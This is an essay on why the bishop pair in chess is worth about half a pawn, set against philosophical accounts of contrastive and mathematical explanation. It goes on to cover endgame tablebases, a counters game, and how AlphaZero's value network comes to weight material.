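Kaufman started with about 925,000 games and kept the nearly 300,000 in which both players were rated at least 2300. (A rating estimates a player's strength from past results, and 2300 is the standard for the title of FIDE Master.) He then picked out games with a particular imbalance, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. The imbalance had to last for six ply, or three moves by each player, to exclude any that arose only briefly during a series of captures. He also required at least 200 games for each comparison, with at least three pawns still on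 the board and at least three off it.

He worked out a performance rating, which is the rating that would fit the results in those games, and compared it with the players' actual ratings. Counting wins alone could mislead, because stronger players might end up on one side of an imbalance more often. He did this separately for White and Black and averaged the two, since White moves first and scores better. He then compared the gain in rating with the gain from an extra pawn, to express each imbalance as a fraction of a pawn.

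The bishop pair was worth half a pawn on average. It was worth less when most of the pawns were still on the board, and more when at least half of them were gone or when the opponent had no bishop or knight left to trade for one of the two bishops. It made little difference whether the opponent had a bishop and a knight or two knights. Without the pair, a bishop and a knight were equal to within 1/50 of a pawn, so the bishop's higher average value came entirely from games in which it had a partner. Kaufman calls this equality a coincidence. In Chinese chess one knight is worth more than two bishops, and in Japanese chess one bishop is worth more than two knights.

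Kaufman's final table values a knight or a bishop at 3¼ pawns, a rook at 5, a queen at 9¾ and the bishop pair at an extra ½. He measured these values from games, in which players seldom give up material for nothing. A player who is a pawn down may have sacrificed it for an attack, and Kaufman assumes that on average the player who is behind has compensation for half of the missing material. Players who give up a bishop for a knight also usually want something in return, such as damage to the opponent's pawns. The half-pawn value therefore comes from comparing the bishop pair with an extra pawn when the opponent has partial compensation for each.

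Later counts agree with him about the direction, and roughly about the size. Barnes, in *Chess game data mining*, used games played since 1990 by players rated at least 2000. He found 25,113 in which two bishops faced two knights for at least six ply with everything else equal. The side with the bishops won 45 per cent of them, drew 28 per cent and lost 27 per cent. If a draw counts as half a win, that is a score of 59 per cent. Two smaller counts from the 1990s had given the bishops nearer 70 per cent, though Barnes finds it unclear how one of them treated draws. His results by the number of pawns each side had are:

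| Pawns each | Won | Drawn | Lost | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41.6% | 31.1% | 27.4% | 2,131 |
| 7 | 42.1% | 27.2% | 30.8% | 10,061 |
| 6 | 46.1% | 28.0% | 25.9% | 10,681 |
| 5 | 50.8% | 26.8% | 22.5% | 5,178 |
| 4 | 52.2% | 30.3% | 17.5% | 1,833 |
| 3 | 51.0% | 35.5% | 13.5% | 602 |
| 2 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 4.9% | 143 |

The share of losses falls at every step from seven pawns to two. The same game can appear in several rows, so the rows are not independent.

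Games between chess programs give a similar figure. *Comments on piece values*, a post on the chess site Lichess, describes a function that predicts the result of such games from the material alone. It values the pair at 0.46 of a pawn when more than 16 pieces (counting pawns) are on the board, and at 0.63 when there are 16 or fewer. Before the pair had its own term, the fit valued a bishop at 0.08 of a pawn more than a knight in the earlier phase and 0.09 more in the later one. Adding the term reduced these gaps to 0.05 and 0.03. Giving pressure its own column reduced the barometer's weight in the same way, though by much more.

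In the same kind of fit, also from the post, having the next move is worth only a hundredth of a pawn. A move can matter enormously in a given position, but the turn alternates while the material stays the same, so knowing whose turn it is adds little to the prediction. The half pawn for the bishop pair is likewise an average contribution to the prediction, and the pair may be worth far more or nothing in a particular position.

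The bishop pair's advantage does not seem to depend on a master's skill in using it. *How some common material imbalances affect your win-rate* reports on 100 million online games. Players rated 1200 to 1400 were 4 to 5 per cent more likely to win if they had the only bishop pair, and the gain was about the same for players rated 2200. Skill makes a large difference to some other imbalances. Having two minor pieces (knights or bishops) for a rook added about 8 per cent for players rated 1000 to 1200 and 35 per cent for those above 2200. The study describes none of Kaufman's filters, so the sizes of these effects are less reliable than the comparison between strong and weak players.

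### Reach, colour and doing the same job twice

Kaufman asks, "Why is the bishop pair so valuable?" and gives two answers. Both are opinions that he did not design his statistics to test.

One answer is that a bishop is inherently stronger than a knight because it can reach more squares on average, but a lone bishop can attack squares of only one colour. The opponent can exploit this, for instance by keeping pieces on the other colour. Two bishops together cover both colours, which removes this weakness and makes each bishop fully effective.

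Kaufman's other explanation is that two bishops are never redundant, because they never stand on or attack squares of the same colour. Two knights, two rooks, or a bishop and a knight can guard the same squares, so one piece may duplicate the other's work.

On an otherwise empty board, bishops on d4 and e4 attack 13 squares each, with no overlap, so they cover 26. Knights on d4 and f4 attack eight squares each, but both attack e2 and e6, so they cover only 14. The bishops cover 12 more squares than the knights, ten because of their longer reach and two because the knights' squares overlap.

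Moving the second knight from f4 to e4 removes the duplication. A knight attacks only squares of the opposite colour to the one it stands on, so two knights on different colours never attack the same square, and here they cover 16. A bishop on d4 and a knight on e4 cover 17 squares, four of them twice, but with the knight on f4 they cover 21 with no overlap. A player with knights can therefore often avoid duplication. Kaufman could reply that he means the squares that pieces can guard over a whole game, which a count at one moment does not measure.

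Measuring reach from the centre of an empty board also overstates the bishops' advantage. Averaged over all 64 squares, a bishop attacks 8.75 squares and a knight 5.25, and in a real game other pieces block the bishop but not the knight. Longer reach can't fully explain the value of the pair, because a lone bishop has it too and is worth no more than a knight.

### Penalties in place of a bonus

If redundancy is the reason, Kaufman says, then in theory we should drop the bonus for two bishops and penalise every other combination of pieces. He keeps the bonus because it is easier to use. For players with exactly two minor pieces each, the two schemes can give identical scores. Suppose we raise the value of each bishop and knight from 3¼ to 3½, and subtract ½ for a bishop with a knight or for two knights. Two bishops are then worth 7 and any other two minor pieces 6½, as with the bonus, so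 we could not determine which scheme is right from any number of games between such players.

The schemes disagree when one side has more minor pieces than the other. With these values, the lead in pawns is:

| Minor pieces | Lead with a bonus | Lead with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Two knights against one knight | 3¼ | 3 |
| One knight against none | 3¼ | 3½ |
| Two bishops against one bishop | 3¾ | 3½ |
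| One bishop against none | 3¼ | 3½ |

If redundant pieces carry a penalty, a player with two knights against one gains half a pawn by exchanging knights, because she trades a partly redundant knight for one that isn't. A player with two bishops against one gains nothing by exchanging bishops. Kaufman draws both conclusions, though he would usually exchange the bishops anyway to simplify the game. Results from such exchanges could test the redundancy explanation if the test accounted for the general advantage of exchanging pieces when ahead.

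A programmer can also test the penalties by adding them to an engine's scoring and seeing whether it wins more games. In emails from December 2018, Kaufman reported that thorough tests in Rybka and Komodo had found significant redundancy between two rooks, or between a queen and a rook. But any redundancy between two knights was worth less than 0.01 of a pawn, and treating a bishop and a knight as redundant "does not work in the chess engines". The best scheme he knew of kept the half-pawn bonus for the bishop pair, made a bishop worth slightly more than a knight, and subtracted something for each rook or queen after the first.

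The penalty scheme in the table requires a penalty of half a pawn for having two knights, but the engines showed almost none. This is fairly strong evidence against redundancy as the reason two bishops are better than two knights, although Kaufman doesn't give the number of games or margins of error in the emails, and the values that suit an engine can differ from those that suit a person. Redundancy is a better explanation for rooks. Two rooks on different rows and columns of an empty board always attack two squares in common, whereas two knights can attack entirely different squares. Kaufman's explanation for the rooks is that a player often has time to use only one of them on an open line.

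That leaves the colour limit as the better supported of his explanations, though the support is thin. If a lone bishop is weaker because it cannot reach squares of the other colour, a piece that can guard those squares should help it. In Kaufman's 1999 data, when each side had an extra knight and there were no other pieces, the player with the bishop clearly did better than the player with only knights, presumably because the extra knight could guard the squares the bishop could not. With other pieces on the board, the extra knights made no difference.

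A more direct test would change the pieces themselves, for example by swapping White's f1 bishop and g1 knight at the start, so that both bishops move on dark squares. The bishops would have about the same reach as before but could not cover any light squares. *Comments on piece values* describes a similar experiment, in which engines played from positions where a piece that moves like a king had replaced a bishop or a knight. Two dark-squared bishops should keep most of the pair's bonus if it comes from reach, but the bonus should vanish or become a penalty if it comes from covering both colours. Even if the bonus vanished, the test would not show whether the colour limit or redundancy was responsible, because two dark-squared bishops would suffer from both.

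### What the question leaves out

Kaufman asks "Why is the bishop pair so valuable?" without saying what the pair is more valuable than. Some philosophers hold that we can't properly answer a why-question until we know the alternative. A contrastive explanation answers "Why this rather than that?" by citing a difference between the two.

Van Fraassen (1980) holds in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that three things determine which question someone is asking. The topic is the fact in question. The contrast-class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, such as the colours with which a material might have burned. The relevance relation determines what sort of reason would count as an answer. For example, if someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, the answer may be that Eve offered him an apple. Someone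 who instead asks why he ate it rather than refusing it may want to know his motives.

A direct answer to a why-question has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of the class, because A". The question presupposes that P is true, the alternatives are false, and at least one relevant reason is true. If the people talking do not accept that P happened and the alternatives did not, or believe that no relevant reason is true, the question does not arise for them and they can reject it. A question can arise before anyone knows its answer.

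Someone who asks "Why half a pawn rather than nothing?" about the bishop pair may want facts about Kaufman's games and method (the evaluator question) or facts about how bishops work (the world question). The two questions can share a topic and a contrast-class, but on Van Fraassen's account they are still different because different kinds of reason are relevant to each.

In his extreme example of this dependence on context, a man builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. If we want to know the builder's purpose, the shadow seems to explain the tower's height, although the flagpole's shadow did not explain the flagpole's height. One could object that the man's wish for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height.

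In *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses contrasts to decide which causes explain. He looks for a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil, his term for the alternative. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) quote his earlier and more exact version, the difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, we have to cite something that helped to cause P and that has no corresponding event in the case where Q did not occur.

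Hempel and Scriven disagreed about whether syphilis could explain a case of paresis. Under the difference condition, the answer depends on the foil, which here is the person the patient is compared with. Syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis if Jones never had syphilis, but not why Smith rather than Doe has paresis if Doe had syphilis too. Syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis in both comparisons.

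David Lewis's rival condition requires us to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. As Lipton points out, if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice. It would still meet Lewis's condition, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton's condition correctly rules out the Monash invitation as an explanation in this case, because the Oxford invitation corresponds to it.

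The foil also matters when we use the bishop pair to explain a single result. Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it shifts probability towards the topic and away from the alternatives. In Barnes's games with two pawns each, the side with the bishops won about 45 per cent, drew 50 and lost 5. Suppose that without the pair, half of these endings would still have been draws and the rest would have split evenly between wins and losses. Having the bishops then raises the odds of a win against a loss from 1 to about 9, but the odds of a win against a draw only from 0.5 to about 0.9. "Because she had both bishops" is therefore a much better answer to "Why did she win rather than lose?" than to "Why did she win rather than draw?"

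A player's two bishops may explain her win better than the winning move does if they keep creating chances, so that when she misses one she soon gets another. If the chance was her only one, the move explains the win better. Lipton discusses a similar case in which a fox kills a rabbit. That fox's position was a cause, but if foxes were plentiful, another would probably have killed the rabbit anyway, so the size of the fox population makes the difference to whether the rabbit lives.

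### Three questions about one bonus

The value of the bishop pair raises at least three contrastive questions, and their answers differ.

Two bishops are better than a bishop and a knight because together they can attack squares of both colours, while a single bishop can attack squares of only one. The rest of the position can be the same for both players, including one of the bishops, so it cannot explain the advantage. The explanation ends at the rule that bishops move diagonally. The history of chess may explain how that rule came about, but its effect on play would be the same whatever that history was.

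The players' pieces also differ in reach and perhaps in redundancy. Lipton admits that his account does not yet cover cases with several differences between the fact and the foil. The contrast narrows Kaufman's question to what a second bishop has that a knight lacks, but it isn't enough to choose between his answers. The engine tests are relevant to that choice.

The pair is worth more with fewer pawns because pawns block bishops, while knights can jump over them. Kaufman says that knights lose value relative to the other pieces as pawns leave the board, because their ability to jump matters less. The explanation therefore ends at the rule that a bishop may not pass through another piece. The colour rule can't explain the change, because it is the same however many pawns there are. Kaufman also found that, apart from the effect of pawns, the value of the pair was remarkably constant whatever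 else was on the board. This suggests that the cause isn't some other change late in the game, such as the loss of other pieces, which tend to disappear along with the pawns. However, he did not run an experiment in which only the pawns changed.

Explaining why the pair is worth half a pawn and not a whole one is much harder. Part of the reason may be that an opponent can break up the pair by exchanging one of the bishops. Barnes found that in about 20 per cent of the games with two to seven pawns each, the player with the pair gave it up before any more pawns left the board. Kaufman's finding that the pair is worth more when the opponent has nothing to exchange for a bishop also fits this explanation. The possibility of an exchange may explain why the value is not higher, but nobody could calculate from it that the value should be half a pawn.

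The figure is also an average over the positions that masters reach. In the engine games it was 0.63 in endgames and 0.46 in the other phase, which suggests that a collection with more endgames would give a higher average. So the answer to this question about bishops depends partly on which positions are in the sample.

Within one kind of position, we could ask again why the pair is worth 0.63 and not 0.9. Kaufman does not derive any such number from the rules. Computers have worked out every line of play for a few endings, such as two bishops against a lone knight, but nobody can do this for chess as a whole. For now, the chain of why-questions ends with the average results of the games, which are the only explanation of the number.

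That need not be a failure. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of the same 1980 book, Van Fraassen recalls that Kepler expected any theory of the heavens to explain why there are exactly six planets. Newton declined to explain this or to give a cause for gravity, and was content that gravity exists and accounts for the motions of the planets and the sea. Van Fraassen concludes that a theory need not explain every fact in its field. Kepler's question also assumed something false, since there are more than six planets. "Why half a pawn?" does too unless it is about the average, because the value changes with the stage of the game.

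### Does a contrast end the questions?

Some people doubt that contrasts do anything new. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa, who holds that explanations are always contrastive, points out that "Why did Jane rather than John do well in chemistry?" needs a very different answer from "Why did Jane do well in chemistry rather than in biology?" Mittelstadt and colleagues report that David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations have to be contrastive. Ruben adds that even if they do, traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts, so the turn to them is interesting but unnecessary. For example, a supporter of the DN model could deduce from laws and particular facts both that the mercury in a thermometer rose and that it did not break the glass.

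Lipton replies that such a deduction may leave out what we wanted to know. A typical DN explanation of the rising mercury assumes that the glass stayed whole, so it explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Even a complete deduction can be unhelpful. If a car is blowing black smoke, a full list of the causes will include many that also keep the car running. A mechanic who removes one of those may stop the smoke by stopping the engine, so the mechanic needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Ruben could accept this and say it shows only how to choose the most useful part of a traditional explanation.

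The same objection applies to the regress. If contrasts only help us choose among causes, naming a foil does not end the why-questions, because we can still ask why the chosen cause holds. For example, bishops gain when pawns disappear because pawns block them, but we can then ask why pieces may not pass through each other.

It can, however, show when one of the questions has a full answer. On Van Fraassen's account, "Why may pieces not pass through each other?" is a new question, because it has a new topic. To answer the question about pawns, we needed a difference between a crowded board and an open one. If blocked diagonals are that difference, the answer doesn't have to explain the origin of the rules. Lipton made a similar point with the moon's equal periods. The contrast adds a way to check whether the answer is complete, because whatever the fact and the foil share stays fixed and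 needs no explanation.

Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". A DN explanation has to give premises that guarantee the result, which is very hard outside simple cases. A contrastive explanation only has to give what was enough to make the difference, because the shared background supplies much of what else the result needed. Someone who wants to know about the background has to choose a different foil.

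A difference between two cases must also be a cause of the outcome to explain it. The barometer fell and a storm came today, and neither happened yesterday, so the barometer's fall is a difference between the two days. Lipton can reject it as an explanation because it did not cause the storm, but he cannot learn that from the contrast. Van Fraassen can rank the drop in pressure above the barometer's fall because the pressure screens off the barometer, but only if somebody has thought of the pressure. In chess, redundancy was a real difference between two bishops and two knights, and it looked like a good explanation until the engines did no better with a penalty for knights.

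## Chess endings solved by exhaustive computation

Kaufman's value of half a pawn for the bishop pair is an average over games that people played, and nobody can derive it from the rules. But when only a few pieces are left, a computer can work out the result of every position from the rules, without any statistics. Programmers store these results in an endgame tablebase, which lists whether each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw with perfect play.

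### Backwards from checkmate

To solve the ending of king and queen against king, a program starts by listing every arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. An ending without pawns stays the same when we turn or reflect the board, so the program only needs to consider ten squares for the black king. This leaves at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements.

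The program then works backwards from the end of the game:

1. It gives the label 0 to every position in which White has checkmated Black.
2. It gives a 1 to every position in which White is to move and can reach a 0.
3. It gives a 2 to every position in which Black is to move, has at least one legal move, and can reach only positions with a 1.
4. It continues in the same way. A position with White to move gets a label if at least one move leads to a position with a label, and a position with Black to move gets one only if every legal move does.
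5. When a round adds no new labels, every position still without one is a draw.

The program labels each position White can win with the number of ply until mate, assuming White mates as fast as he can and Black holds out as long as he can. Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, and Black, to move, has a king on c8. Black can move only to b8 or d8, and White then mates with the queen on b7 or d7, so the label is 2. If the white king is on c5 instead and it is White's move, he can reach the first position by moving the king to c6, so the label is 3. In endings that Black can win too, the program labels his wins the same way.

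Captures and promotions lead to endings with different pieces, and programmers have to build the tables for those endings first. For rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, this means 175 eight-piece endings, according to Lichess' *Op1*. If pawns always became queens, programmers would need only eight of these endings, but some positions would then get the wrong result because players sometimes have to promote to a rook, bishop or knight.

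The finished table amounts to a proof about each position. If it lists a win for White, White has a winning answer to every defence, including defences nobody has tried. If it lists a draw, neither player can force a win. These results don't depend on how strong any real players were or how often the position has come up.

Tables now exist for every ending with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. The seven-piece set covers about 420 trillion positions and took five months to compute in 2018, according to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*. Eight pieces give about 90 times as many positions, and Lichess says a full set is "not on the horizon". In 2025 Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas put a partial set online. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same column, so that neither can promote without a capture.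 These are only 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games, probably because every game starts with eight such pairs.

The longest win with seven pieces takes 549 moves to reach mate, but in ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), Bourzutschky objects to counting that way. In that win, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and the real difficulty lies in the ending that follows. Bourzutschky prefers to count moves until mate, a winning capture or a winning promotion, which is called the depth to conversion. By that count, the seven-piece record is 517 moves. Lichess gives the same length as 1,034 half-moves and credits a Moscow team in 2012, though ChessBase says Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval had announced a 517-move win in May 2006.

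The longest eight-piece win that Bourzutschky had reported by 2022 takes 584 moves, and nothing longer seems to have appeared since. Many people had expected a win of more than 1,000 moves. Each side has a pawn in the 584-move win, although ChessBase presents it as a result about endings without pawns.

### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for a player who has only a knight against two bishops. The player puts the knight one step diagonally in from a corner, for example on b7, and keeps the king beside it. Kling and Horwitz thought the bishops could not break this defence. Theorists still considered the ending a draw in 1975, according to The Spectator's *Brace of bishops*. Its columnist won the ending that year without knowing the right method. He tried to crowd the black king and knight into a corner, and won the knight in 25 moves.

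In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson built the table for this ending. It showed that the bishops win from almost every position, with exceptions such as those where Black can capture a bishop at once. In the worst case White needs 66 moves to win the knight and 78 to give mate. The experts had been wrong for 132 years. An evaluator fitted to master games from before 1983 would probably have been wrong too, because players who believed the ending was a draw would often have agreed to a draw.

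Part of the result has a short explanation. Two bishops, unlike two knights, can force checkmate against a lone king, so White wins if he can capture the knight without losing a bishop. The bishops must stand on different colours. Two dark-squared bishops can never mate a lone king, because they attack no light squares and the white king can't guard all the light squares next to the black king. Kaufman suggested that bishops are more valuable as a pair in general partly because each is limited to one colour, and in this ending we can prove that the limit matters.

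The tablebase is the only full answer anyone has to why White can always win the knight. The grandmaster John Nunn has written books that turn tablebase results into advice for players. The advice helps, but it doesn't replace the tablebase as a proof. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, who played through some of the longest six-piece wins, thought a grandmaster understands them no better than a beginner.

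A player who has seen the table may still ask why the bishops win, and the question seems reasonable. On the DN model, however, there is nothing left to explain, because the win follows from the rules by valid steps and a program has checked all of them. On that model, the player is either confused or wants a lesson rather than an explanation. A game small enough to solve on paper shows what the player may still lack.

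### Twelve counters

Two players take turns to remove 1, 2 or 3 counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. We can solve the game backwards, as with chess. A player who faces an empty pile has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. With 1, 2 or 3 left, the player to move takes them all. With 4 left, every move leaves the opponent 1, 2 or 3, so the player to move loses. The table continues like this:

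| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses |

The next losing number is 12. If we fitted an evaluator to games between perfect players, "divisible by 4" would predict every result. Logistic regression would have no finite best weight for this feature, because a more extreme weight would always make the recorded results slightly more probable. The feature would look much weaker in games between players who move at random, where the player to move at 8 wins about 46 per cent of the time.

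We can also prove this without a table. Suppose the pile is a multiple of 4. The second player can answer 1 with 3, 2 with 2 and 3 with 1, so each pair of moves removes 4 counters and leaves a smaller multiple of 4. Eventually the pile is empty after one of the second player's moves, so the second player has taken the last counter. If the pile is not a multiple of 4, the player to move takes the remainder after division by 4 and then follows the second player's strategy.

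So someone who asks why the player to move loses at 12 could get three answers:

- 12 is divisible by 4, and against good play the player to move always loses at such numbers.
- Any move leaves 11, 10 or 9, and the opponent can win from each of them.
- The opponent can make each pair of moves total 4, and so will take the last counter.

The first answer gives a much better correlation than the barometer's. It has no exceptions, and it supports claims about what would have happened, such as that the player would have lost with 16 counters. Unlike the barometer's, it doesn't depend on a hidden third factor such as air pressure. But it doesn't explain what dividing by 4 has to do with taking counters.

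The second answer, from the table, does explain something. We can ask why the opponent wins from 9, then follow the table down until we reach an empty pile. Each step holds even if we haven't taken the next one, so this why-regress is benign, and it ends. But someone who follows it to the end still won't know why every fourth number is a losing one. The third answer explains the spacing, and we can use it to work out what happens under other rules. If players may take up to 4 counters, the losing numbers are multiples of 5. If the limit is unchanged but whoever takes the last counter loses, a player facing 1 has lost, and the same replies make 5, 9 and 13 losing numbers too.

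The table is closer to the proof than it looks. Each entry depends only on the three before it. A losing number makes the next three numbers winning, and three winning numbers in a row make the next one losing, so the pattern repeats forever. Anyone who notices this while filling in the table can explain the spacing without mentioning replies that add up to 4.

### Proofs that explain

Mathematicians and philosophers have long distinguished proofs that explain a result from proofs that only establish it. Lange uses an example from a calculator's keypad, where the digits 1 to 9 form a square. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal in either direction, and then typing them again in reverse, gives a six-digit number such as 123321 (from a row) or 951159 (from a diagonal). All sixteen of these numbers are divisible by 37. One proof is to divide each of them by 37, which leaves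 the result looking like a coincidence.

Another proof starts from the fact that the three digits always rise or fall in equal steps. We can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d, and the six-digit number is then

111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221 × (91a + 10d)

Since 1,221 is 33 × 37, every such number is divisible by 37. The result is no longer a coincidence, because the same feature of the keypad produces it in all sixteen cases.

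A tablebase is a very large proof by cases. A proof by cases can explain its result, as the proof about counters does. That proof has three cases, one for each number of counters the first player can take, and the reply works for the same reason in each. In the bishops' ending, the table gives a separate line of play for each position, and nobody has found one idea that covers them all, which may be why the table seems not to explain anything.

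Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* surveys some accounts of what makes a proof explanatory. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley look for patterns in how the result would have differed if something else had differed. Frans and Weber adapt the idea of a mechanism to mathematics, but they replace its activities with factors that make a difference to the result, so their view is close to that of Baron, Colyvan and Ripley. On both accounts, the third answer about counters is a good explanation because it shows how the losing numbers depend on the most counters a player may take.

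We could get information about what depends on what by running the program again with different rules. If players may take up to 4 counters, the new table will show losing numbers at 5, 10 and 15. But we would need to compare several tables and guess the pattern, which would leave us with a new correlation to explain.

Unificationists hold that we explain results by bringing many of them under one pattern of argument. Buijsman thinks this view may transfer to mathematics more easily, though he notes it has critics. Tablebases seem to meet the unificationist standard too well, because the same labelling procedure solves the game of counters, every small chess ending and any other finite game of this kind, and so should be one of the best explanations there are. A unificationist would have to explain why a procedure this general still leaves chess players asking why.

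For a single position, I think the table ends the chain of why-questions, because it gives White's winning move against every defence and every step follows from the rules. Players who keep asking why usually want to know what the winning positions have in common. The table doesn't answer that question, and there may be no answer. The keypad numbers turned out to have a common reason, but nothing guarantees that there is an explanation shorter than the table for why two bishops beat a knight.

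### The evaluator as a piece of mathematics

In a game with fixed rules, the world question about perfect play is mathematical. Buijsman argues that questions about why a learned model gives a particular output are mathematical too. On his view, a machine learning system is an abstract object, a function fitted to data, and the computer running it is only one concrete version of it. Someone who asks why an Othello position scores 1.2 isn't asking about the electrical charges in a chip that cause the score to appear on a screen, because any other working computer would give the same score. He concludes that the causal-mechanical account does not apply directly to such systems.

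If Buijsman is right, the evaluator question has the same two kinds of answer as the question about counters. In the Othello example, the weighted sum both proves the score and explains it. For a neural network with millions of weights, we could write out every multiplication and addition that led to the score. This would prove the score, but a reader would understand it no better than Krabbé understood his six-piece wins. Buijsman limits his claim to versions without bugs or malfunctions, so he can accept that engineers often need to know about the physical computer, for example when a faulty chip gives a wrong score.

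His view has trouble with direction, because explanations usually run one way but mathematical inferences often run both ways. The game of counters has the same problem as the flagpole and the shadow. We can deduce that 12 is lost from the fact that 9, 10 and 11 are won. Nobody would say that 9 is won because 12 is lost, yet we can make that deduction too, since a player at 12 could otherwise take 3 and win.

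For learned models, Buijsman answers that programs carry out their steps in order, so earlier values can't depend on later ones. This works for tablebases too, because a program has to label 9 before it can label 12. He accepts that it won't work for every mathematical explanation. One of his examples is a theorem that certain statistical definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, except in special cases. The theorem explains why a model that is fair by one definition is unfair by another, but it involves no steps that a computer carries out in order. We don't really need the program for the counters either, because the rules let a player go from 12 to 9 but not from 9 to 12, and the result at each number depends on where play can go next.

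Some questions about the evaluator aren't mathematical, even when we view it mathematically. Buijsman discusses face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin because the training data consisted mainly of lighter-skinned faces. The resulting function follows mathematically from those data and the fitting procedure, but why the data contained so few darker-skinned faces is a question about the people who collected them.

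### Why these rules?

The chains about counters and bishops end at the rules that players may take up to three counters and that a bishop moves diagonally. One can still ask why a bishop moves diagonally, and the answer is historical. Its predecessor in medieval chess jumped exactly two squares along a diagonal, and European players adopted the present move in the late fifteenth century. As with the bishop pair, though, that history is separate from the rule's effect on play.

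A change in the rules of tournament chess shows the separation clearly. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. FIDE, the international chess federation, raised the limit to 75 moves for two bishops against a knight in 1988, because tablebases had revealed wins that took more than fifty. The Spectator mentions the longer limit as current. FIDE went back to fifty in 1992. So a position in which White needed 66 moves to win the knight was a win in 1990 and a draw in 1993, although the pieces stood on the same squares and moved in the same way. The rule explains the difference, and the tablebases partly explain why a committee at FIDE changed the rule.

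A rule may be a brute fact, but Kappes describes another possibility in *Self-Explanation and Empty-Base Explanation*. He divides an explanation into a result, the reasons for it (its base), and a link that connects the two. If a rose is red because it is crimson, its being crimson is the reason, and the link is that being crimson makes it red. An empty-base explanation has no reasons, and the link explains the result on its own. For example, we might explain why the sun is either shining or not shining by saying that this is part of what "or" and "not" are. Since this explanation gives no reasons, nobody can ask for the reasons behind them. Kappes suggests, half joking, that we could express such explanations with "just because".

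Kappes does not discuss games, but their rules fit his account well. Moving diagonally is part of what it is to be a bishop in chess. Dasgupta would perhaps call this fact autonomous and deny that it has an explanation. On Kappes's view it does have one, so someone who believes that everything has an explanation need not make an exception for rules.

Even when an explanation has an empty base, we can still ask about its link, for example why moving diagonally is part of being a bishop. Kappes recognizes this and says that only an explanation whose link is the very fact it explains would leave nothing further to explain. He has trouble finding a convincing example. One candidate is a proposition whose only content is that it has an empty-base explanation, which he admits is rather little.

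For a tablebase, the rules are part of what the game is, even though people went on calling the game chess when FIDE changed the fifty-move rule and when the bishop got its new move. A different limit on moves gives a different game in this sense, with a different table. In the same way, if a child playing with counters asks why she may not take four, "because that's the game we're playing" is a complete answer. The version that allows four is a different game, in which the losing positions are the multiples of 5.

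## Piece values in AlphaZero and Stockfish

Nobody can compute a table for all of chess, so a program that plays the full game has to estimate which side is doing better. Programmers used to write the estimate themselves, starting from piece values much like the beginner's 3, 3, 5 and 9. The AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero without such values. Its estimate comes from a neural network that started with random weights and was trained without human games. Yet after training, the network scores positions roughly as if a knight were worth three pawns.

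The network takes a position and returns a probability for every possible move, along with a number v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that predicts the result. AlphaZero uses both outputs to search ahead before it moves. It trains by playing against itself. Each training step adjusts the weights to bring v closer to the results of those games and the move probabilities closer to the moves the search preferred. The updated network then plays the next games.

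### Material before king safety

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed this network through a million training steps. They wanted to know how v depended on material, but the network has no entry for the value of a knight that anyone could look up. So they fitted a much simpler function to the network's own output:

v̂ = tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅ + b)

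The d's are the player's lead in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and tanh maps the sum to between −1 and 1. They chose the w's and the constant b to minimize the average gap between v̂ and v over a large set of positions from human games. Then they repeated the fit for copies of the network saved at different stages of training. After 128,000 steps, the w's were close to the conventional piece values.

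They also tried six broader features from the scoring function of an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. Material began to predict v at about 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility mattered only from about 32,000. Space, roughly the amount of the board a player controls, began to matter later still and never got much weight.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, reached a similar view before he saw these numbers. He looked at 100 games between the networks from steps 16,000 and 32,000, and thought the earlier one misjudged material in complicated positions and lost games through bad exchanges. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, the main improvement he noticed was in king safety.

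The w's are the weights in v̂, which only summarises how the network scores a certain collection of positions. If players who are a knight ahead also tend to have safer kings, and the network responds to king safety, some of that response will end up in the knight's weight. McGrath and colleagues give a similar warning about another of their methods, which tries to read chess concepts from the network's internal activations. They can't tell whether they have found the concept or something correlated with it. The regression describes well how v varies with material, but it doesn't show how the network computes v.

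### From the weights to the game

We can ask why v goes up when White has an extra knight. One answer is that the network's weights turn the new position into a higher number. The network has those weights because training adjusted them to predict the results of games, and this raised v for an extra knight because the side with the extra knight usually won. These answers are all about AlphaZero and the games it played. Why that side usually won is a question about chess, so asking it takes us from the evaluator question to the world question.

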